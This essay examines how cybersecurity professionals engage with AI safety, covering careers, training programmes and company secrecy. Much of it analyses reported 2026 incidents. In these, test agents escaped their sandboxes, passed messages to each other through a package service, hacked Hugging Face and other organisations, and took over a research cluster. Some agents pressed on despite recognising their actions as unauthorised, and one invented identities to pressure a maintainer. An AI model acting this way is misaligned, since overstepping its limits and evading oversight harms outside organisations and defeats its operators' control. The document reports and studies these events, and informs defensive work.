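Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers came to build their own institutions. Universities were slow and short of computing power, and until recently most academics saw the researchers as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Much of the money for the new institutions came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. One such donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from inside the same network.

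Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. A security engineer at a bank is unlikely to be among those colleagues. Joining the Alignment Forum is also hard for an outsider, because new members have to earn the trust of existing ones, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough.

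There are practical reasons for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Alex Altair, who had recently recruited for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Hiring acquaintances makes sense for a team of five, but if every team does it, a stranger has no way to become known.

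This separation also affects how far outsiders can trust the results. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the research on scheming, and that people who already fear rogue AI may too readily interpret ambiguous behaviour as scheming. It compares this to the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. Security experts could help because they are used to demanding a working demonstration.

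Several readers objected to Transformer's account. One thought it was a few years out of date, because groups such as BlueDot Impact now advertise on LinkedIn to find outsiders. Another pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants and wanted to fund twice as many projects as it could afford. A third, commenting at Transformer, had the opposite complaint, that newcomers who don't share the pessimism are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". None of them wrote specifically about security staff.

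Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has written on existential safety with Krueger, worried that other effective altruists would think that talking to people in cybersecurity meant giving up on existential risk, because that field had not historically taken such risk seriously. He was predicting this reaction, and he argued against it. He considered cybersecurity one of the areas most exposed to advanced AI, and thought that people in it would become easier to persuade as AI disasters became easier to imagine. He urged anyone who had given up on persuading a particular group to think again. His comment is evidence that one insider thought the stigma likely enough to argue against, but it doesn't show how common the stigma was.

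Farlow has described similar treatment, saying she felt that people in AI safety dismissed her work on the security of existing systems as too short-term.

Security professionals can be just as hard to reach. In a discussion of Bloomfield's *80,000 Hours career review*, a guide to security careers, one commenter recalled asking the CISO of a large technology company how AI start-ups should guard against the theft of dangerous models. The CISO suggested buying cyber insurance. The commenter objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a stolen model to brainwash its citizens. The CISO first replied that nobody could sue the start-up for that, but then agreed. The commenter thought the CISO was unused to considering harm beyond the company, not callous. The firm with the invented risk register reasoned the same way.

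### From a bank to an AI company

Someone who has defended a bank's network for eight years and wants to work on loss of control of AI could use most of what they know. Bloomfield writes that organisations working on catastrophic risks mostly need defensive skills, such as securing laptops, cloud services and staff accounts. They also need someone who can persuade colleagues to put up with the inconvenience. Specialists in breaking into systems have fewer options, because only very large organisations employ them directly, and consultancies decide which clients their testers work for.

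A cybersecurity defender may not know much about machine learning. Nova DasSarma told 80,000 Hours, when asked about jobs at Anthropic, that strong software engineers can often learn what they need, since the engineering is sometimes the harder part.

There are plenty of openings in information security, which accounted for 91 of the 825 jobs (11%) on the 80,000 Hours job board in March 2025. AI companies often say that these roles are important but hard to fill, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*. When Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was looking for a security specialist, he asked a professional to keep an eye out for candidates. The professional laughed and said that all the good people already had exciting, highly paid jobs in which they barely had to work. The CISOs who called their teams understaffed might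 disagree that the work is so light, but the anecdote suggests that the best-known specialists are hard to attract.

Many of these employers also want recruits who already care about catastrophe. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) that they had struggled to hire security professionals without this concern. They attributed the difficulty to high demand and their own unusual circumstances. Motivation can also matter in the work itself. A commenter on Bloomfield's guide described contractors who wrote a security policy for a company with altruistic goals and warned its staff not to cost it a sale.

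How much pay the defender gives up depends on the employer. Bloomfield cites median US pay of more than $100,000 for security analysts in 2021, which a large AI company can easily match. Going back to university for a doctorate would cost the defender far more. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. At a small non-profit, the defender might be the only security specialist and have nobody to learn from. Bloomfield therefore advises people to spend their first few years somewhere with a good security team, which someone with eight years' experience has already done.

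Security experts who move into AI will most likely take a job protecting an AI company's models. Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), the record of a workshop in San Francisco, summarises a talk by Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic. Large models take up terabytes, and a small part of one is no use to a thief, so Warr proposed limiting how fast any data can leave the computers that hold the model. A thief could copy two terabytes of model weights in 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second, which would give the company far longer to notice.

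This limit would hinder an AI agent as well as a thief, as would the interfaces that Nevo's study recommended. Finding out whether a model would try to escape is a different job, and fewer employers offer it. One that does is the UK AI Security Institute, where Daisy Newbold-Harrop, whom the AI Security Forum lists as a participant, works on testing how inclined advanced models are to behave harmfully.

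### Workshops, forums and bootcamps

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded in 1986, has brought cryptographers and security researchers together with AI researchers for several years. Sixty people attended its 2024 workshop, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and MIRI. Several blockchain organisations sponsored the workshop. Foresight described the overlap between AI and security as still "nascent". It also gives grants, including one to Farlow to study how likely attacks on AI are.

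Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop*, held in Berlin in 2026, was for about 80 people, with a $10,000 prize for the project that participants liked best. One talk was about verifying safety properties with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An AI company might use one to prove to a regulator that it is running the same model that passed a safety test, without handing over the weights, but the proof couldn't show that the test was any good. Foresight's *Secure AI* programme also supports seven early-career fellows a year. Foresight publishes the talks and the names of the people it funds, but these are evidence of activity more than of results.

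The AI Security Forum meets where security professionals already gather. It began in August 2023 as an afternoon of talks and workshops near DEF CON, with support from effective altruist funders, according to *Announcing the Existential InfoSec Forum*. The 2024 organisers dropped "existential" from the name, which may have made it easier for security staff to explain the trip to their managers. The reasons for holding it hadn't changed, and in *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24* the organisers wrote that transformative AI had a significant chance of arriving within ten years and that securing it was essential to preventing a global catastrophe.

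By 2025 the AI Security Forum in Las Vegas was an event for about 200 people. One of its eight themes was "AI as an insider risk", and most of the others concerned theft, attacks or testing. Speakers at an AI Security Forum event in Washington that year included two members of Congress and NVIDIA's chief security officer, and the organisers have since planned a second. Wim van der Schoot, who ran the first forum in 2023, now works in security engineering at Anthropic, according to the AI Security Forum's *AI Sec Forum People*. He was evidently interested in the subject before the forum existed, so his move is weak evidence of the forum's effect on anyone else.

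The AI Security Bootcamp has run courses for both AI safety researchers and security professionals. The first, in London in August 2025, offered AI safety researchers four weeks of security training paid for by Open Philanthropy, according to *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*. *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* advertised 10 to 12 places for experienced security professionals on a free seven-day course in April 2026. The timetable began with threat models that included misalignment, then covered designing sandboxes that an AI system can't escape, detecting AI systems that run without permission, and AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its operators. These topics are much closer to loss of control than those in most security training. The course overlapped with Black Hat Asia, so participants presumably missed much of that conference, but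 they could stay on for DEF CON Singapore.

Experienced security professionals who can't leave their jobs for a week can instead join the *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, which puts them in small research teams that work remotely for four months. A listing for what appears to be the same programme, *AI Security Fellowship*, describes it as part-time.

Together these programmes reach perhaps a few hundred people a year, many of them AI researchers, while the cybersecurity profession has millions of members. Adding up attendance would also count some people twice. Nitzan Shulman of Heron, for example, was security lead for the Singapore bootcamp and took part in Foresight's Berlin workshop.

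None of the programmes' announcements or reports includes a measurement of the effect on participants' later work. This would be difficult to measure, since the Singapore bootcamp favoured applicants who were already interested in risks from advanced AI and might have changed jobs anyway. The organisers could compare the people they accepted with those who only just missed out, but both groups would be very small. Suppose 12 people take the course, 12 similar applicants don't, and six of the 24 later move into AI work. Even if the course had no effect, there would be a 32% chance that four or more of the six had taken it. The organisers would have to combine results from several years of courses to learn much.

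Ordinary professional training reaches people who would never apply to a specialist bootcamp. In May 2026 CIAT, a US college, announced a five-day class for SecAI+, a certificate from the industry body CompTIA. It covers monitoring AI systems, responding to incidents and complying with standards such as OWASP's list of risks. A unit on AI agents that misbehave even when no one is attacking them would fit easily into that syllabus, and might reach more working defenders than a bootcamp would.

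### What companies let their experts say

A security expert who joins an AI company gains access to its models but may not be free to discuss them. From around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what staff could publish, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee said policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

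This testimony is anonymous, concerns one company and comes from research staff. Security staff have always had more to keep confidential. 80,000 Hours tried to get security staff from AI companies on its podcast, and Wiblin thought it understandable that they would limit what they revealed. A bank's security team wouldn't describe its defences in public either. But the same secrecy could also hide an embarrassing failure, such as an agent that escaped a test environment, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

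Companies don't silence their experts completely. Warr explained a defence at a workshop that published a summary of his talk. Milad Nasr of Anthropic told the Stanford conference about attacks that get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Bolina signed the extinction statement while he was Google DeepMind's CISO. These examples show what companies will tolerate, but any talks they blocked would leave no public record.

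Grants let some experts study AI without joining an AI company. The AI Safety Fund, described in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, has more than $10 million and has paid University of Illinois researchers to assess the cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers. But some of the fund's money comes from AI developers, so its grantees aren't wholly independent of them.

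Foresight takes a different approach to the problem, holding most discussions at its Berlin workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. An engineer from an AI company can then speak more frankly. But a defender who wasn't in the room and hears a claim second-hand can't find out who made it or ask what the evidence was.

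## How security experts explain AI agents that attacked real systems

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by the autumn Anthropic, Google and Meta had reported incidents of their own. The security trade press covered these incidents as a series of data breaches, so security professionals no longer had to attend an AI safety workshop to hear about harm without an attacker.

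### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. As in other capture-the-flag tests, an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden flag. OpenAI reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that it meant to keep off the internet. The agents could still install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted.

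According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in the package service. Some also found a way through it to the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours that month, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI admits in its longer technical report that staff traced the alert to agents using the package service as a message board, and advised that the test need not stop.

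The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline and found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. Over the following days, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some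 stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and many had impossible tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags. But the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

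Some agents refused to take part, but many joined in even though their reasoning text described the attack as outside their task. OpenAI describes one that stopped because the action looked unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks. OpenAI didn't pay them, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models and let the company redact non-public information. Their numbers are approximate, because they spent only six days at OpenAI and read the transcripts largely with AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". They still had far more evidence than the security experts who commented in July.

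### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered outsiders' systems without permission on three occasions. US Rep. Lieu's office notes that, unlike in the OpenAI case, the models didn't have to break out of their test environment, because a contractor had mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

Google's Gemini got into one company's system by guessing a password and into two others with publicly listed credentials, according to The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*. Tom's Guide's *You cannot govern what you cannot see* reports that the break-ins happened during a test by the security firm Irregular. Meta also disclosed that its AI had hacked another organisation.

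In June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while looking for information it needed for a task. OpenAI discovered this in August but didn't tell the Australian authorities until 10 September. Sabin (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. Many of the newly reported cases involved databases and websites that were already public, so the total includes cases that weren't serious break-ins.

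### Negligence

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, considers the Hugging Face hack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. He is a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he was criticising a company he has ties to. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* quotes him alongside Vishal Misra, a vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia University. Misra described the sandboxes as extremely lax and said that "no security engineer would ever let that system run."

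In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had not gone rogue, because it had cheated on a task somebody gave it. He called letting it get so far "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

Several vendors took the same view. CovertSwarm, which sells penetration tests, published *The OpenAI agent didn’t “go rogue”. The containment failed*. Bernard Montel of Tenable, which sells security software, argued in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* that the word “rogue” gives companies a scapegoat for poor engineering. Vendors have an interest in this diagnosis because they can sell a remedy for poor controls more easily than one for misalignment.

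Even so, OpenAI's account supports much of the diagnosis. The company already had software that monitors its agents' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted alerts that staff missed or didn't act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance.

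The charge is less clear-cut for the sandbox itself. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, which could happen to any company. But OpenAI's decision to resume the tests is much harder to defend, because it had found two days earlier that agents had taken over the package service, and it left the same service in place.

Negligence explains how the agents got out, but it is a weaker explanation of why they tried. Misra says they did exactly what OpenAI had trained them to do, including communicating with one another. OpenAI largely confirms this. In one training task, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work in teams led to the unauthorised messages.

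Yet a model that has learned from its rewards to do things its developers don't want is misaligned. An alignment researcher could accept nearly everything Misra said about the cause, but the two would probably disagree about whether "negligence" is enough to describe it.

### Early evidence of loss of control

Some security experts think the incident was a warning about AI agents in general. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta and later co-founded the start-up Abundant Security, regarded OpenAI's testing as entirely normal, but thought models had become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems. He told Scientific American that people would come to see the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety". He also thought OpenAI should probably have cut the tests off from the outside world completely, though he said he didn't know the details of its set-up.

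Katie Moussouris, who launched the US government's first programme of rewards for reporting software flaws, called the hack "a harbinger of incidents to come". In *OpenFace*, a post from Luta Security, the company she runs, she compares AI developers to Marie Curie, who carried radium in her pockets before anyone knew how to contain it. Moussouris agrees with Misra that the model did what its makers told it to do, but she is alarmed that nobody foresaw how. She advises every organisation that uses agents to update its threat model before an agent acting on its own does harm. The post ends by offering the company's help with this.

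In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) compares the agents to genies that grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. He argues that OpenAI can add a rule against stealing test answers, but he expects other unwanted solutions because people never specify a goal completely. He calls the incident "a major security failure". Schneier wrote before OpenAI and METR published their reports. He believed the agents had gone to Hugging Face to read the answers, which turned out to be only partly right.

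Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor, helped the research group Transluce investigate later incidents. He told Sabin that the hacks were limited and rudimentary, but called it "quite concerning" that they happened at all. In one case, an agent looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing the website for security flaws, though no one had mentioned hacking.

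These experts all expect such behaviour to recur, which is an important part of the argument about loss of control, but they don't predict that people will permanently lose control of AI. The phrase "loss of control" comes more often from AI researchers, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*, he says OpenAI lost "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to the agents. OpenAI says the agents had full access to one research cluster, so Russell may be overstating the scale.

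Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alert on 19 July. It reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, except for one version it found and stopped six days later. Because there was a clear path to regaining control, the incident doesn't meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It does meet the looser one, which includes temporary losses, because the agents had been acting outside human direction for weeks. OpenAI writes that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

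Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, worries about a more lasting loss of control, in which an agent could rent or hack computers elsewhere and run where its developer couldn't switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that this is "completely unrealistic" for now, because the most capable models need huge data centres and few places could host them. His objection will weaken if capable models come to need less hardware. It also doesn't apply to an agent that stays on its developer's own computers, as OpenAI's did.

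### Would better sandboxes end the problem?

If negligence is enough to explain the incidents, they should become rare once companies isolate their tests and monitor them properly. Aleksandar Valjarevic made that prediction in Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026), saying that if companies put basic controls in place, "these kinds of things should not be happening". He runs HelpAG, a security company that sells such controls. If the incidents are early evidence of loss of control, they should continue as models improve, occur during ordinary tasks as well as hacking tests, and sometimes happen despite new defences.

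The Anthropic incidents fit Valjarevic's prediction, because the models had internet access that somebody should have removed. OpenAI has tested how often a model attacks its surroundings during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get with ChatGPT. That is strong evidence that ordinary safeguards matter, although OpenAI ran the test itself and has a reason to reassure its customers.

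A reduction of that size may still not be enough for a company that runs very large numbers of agents. As a made-up example, suppose one agent in 1,000 would break into something without safeguards, and one in 100,000 would do so with them. A test with 50,000 agents would produce about 50 break-ins without safeguards. With safeguards, the chance of at least one break-in would still be 1 − 0.99999^50,000, or about 39%. This calculation assumes that the agents act independently, but at OpenAI, agents that found a way out shared it on the message board, so one failure could lead to hundreds.

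The events of early July are the best evidence against relying on sandboxes alone. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about, and the agents found others within about a day of restarting. Their main way out became a package service that OpenAI had installed partly so that they could get software without contacting the internet directly. A sceptic can fairly reply that the repair was hurried and that a competent team would have removed the service, as OpenAI later did, though that would have meant removing something installed partly as a precaution.

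The cases involving divorce records and Australian health statistics also show that agents can start looking for flaws without being given a hacking task. The UK AI Security Institute found similar behavior in a cyber evaluation that it ran more than 100 times. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and in one of them it invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, according to *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*, an ITWeb article by the security vendor Arctic Wolf.

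On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour was an unintended effect of training models to resist prompt injection. A sandbox could limit the damage from such scripts, but it wouldn't stop a model from writing them.

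The number of disclosures is poor evidence for either prediction. Many of the incidents in the news in September happened between April and July, and companies found them by going back through old records. The reports therefore don't show that agents misbehaved more often after July. To test the predictions, somebody would have to publish the number of incidents per run for each model and set of safeguards, along with how thoroughly people had looked for them.

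Both explanations are probably true, on the evidence so far. OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The agents might never have reached Hugging Face if the monitoring had been on, and there would have been less for it to catch if they had been trained better. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research accepts the word "rogue" in the limited sense that the agents went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he insists that a company that builds an AI has to be able to contain it.

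The title of FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) expresses a related view. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that arises when small faults interact in a complicated system. OpenAI describes the incident in similar terms, as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination seems less rare than OpenAI suggests, since its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

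### Competing remedies

People who blame negligence want companies to pay for carelessness. Montel, the Tenable executive, told TechRadar that developers and the companies that deploy agents should be strictly liable for the losses an unconstrained agent causes. He also wants security certificates for agents, and expects insurers to refuse cover to companies that can't show adequate limits. Strict liability would make harm to outsiders a financial risk for the firm itself. According to ITWeb, several US states have already subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach.

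Those who see a wider problem also want better containment, but most don't think it will be enough. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, supports tighter sandboxes, monitoring and earlier testing, but says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that none of these solves the underlying difficulty of building a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. METR proposes something closer to a plane crash inquiry than a security audit. According to The Decoder, it wants independent investigators to trace serious misbehaviour to its causes, including the training that may have encouraged it.

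Moussouris would require AI companies to notify anyone their models harm, a rule that might have led to an earlier warning to the Australian authorities. She opposes stricter guardrails on the models that companies sell to the public. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading US models, the models' restrictions on cybersecurity work blocked them, so they used a Chinese model. Schneier also complains about these restrictions.

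The security experts disagree about wider controls. Jen Easterly, who now runs RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA Conference, wants the strongest developers to meet the highest standards for testing and disclosure. In *Guardrails Aren't Optional*, she also calls for the US and China to discuss how to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu's office calls for a kill switch. Schneier thinks kill switches, pauses and export controls are futile because other countries won't adopt them and anyone can run a freely available model such as China's Kimi K3. He would instead give defenders the best AI available.

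Schneier's argument is persuasive about criminals, who can choose a model without restrictions, but less so about accidents inside a known company. A US rule on how to contain tests could have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI, whatever companies in China did.

### Absorbed into ordinary security work

Most of the profession has responded by treating misbehaving agents as one more risk to manage. In October SentinelOne, where Guerrero-Saade works, announced a product that finds a company's AI agents, limits what they can reach and monitors what they do. *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) treats the risk from an approved agent "going off course" as equal to the risk from an attacker, and says the product will stop such an agent "like any other threat". CrowdStrike, a rival that advised OpenAI on its investigation, sells a tool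 for shutting agents down.

Such products had many potential customers. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals from January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Only 11% said they automatically blocked an agent that went beyond its assigned task. Another 38% waited for a person to approve the action, and 24% only recorded it.

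Consultants and service providers gave customers similar advice. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), Kristin Lowery of Optiv calls the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern" rather than a one-off flaw. Her view is close to that of Moussouris and Schneier, but she and the other executives mostly recommend listing agents, checking their permissions, recording their actions and assigning responsibility for each one. Rocky Giglio, whose company sells help with this, said the answer was "almost too simple, which is good security practice".

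In Global Security Mag's *Wenn KI ihre Grenzen überschreitet*, Laura Ellis of Arctic Wolf says that people should take warnings about uncontrolled AI seriously, and that whether AI becomes an existential threat is an important debate. But she thinks individual companies can't protect themselves against that threat today, whereas they can manage agents like any other account with extensive access. This is reasonable advice to a customer, but it leaves the question of existential risk to others.

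In the security part of its technical report, OpenAI itself treats the incident as a more familiar problem. It warns that criminals and other attackers will adopt groups of agents like these, and advises organisations to prepare. That warning may well be right, but no attacker had directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI discusses why they did it in a separate part of the report, on alignment.

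Engagement has therefore grown in the sense that security teams now plan for agents that do harm without an attacker, which many had little reason to do before July. They have mostly added work on access control, monitoring and assigning responsibility, all of which would have helped at OpenAI. Far fewer have studied why training produces agents that behave this way, and a bank that buys its models from another company has little control over how they are trained.

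There are exceptions. Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix sells monitoring software, said in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* that if AI companies can't align their models or trace their reasoning, the choice is between pausing and rethinking prevention altogether. Cable did research as well as comment, helping to find new incidents, but he advised companies to monitor their agents closely.
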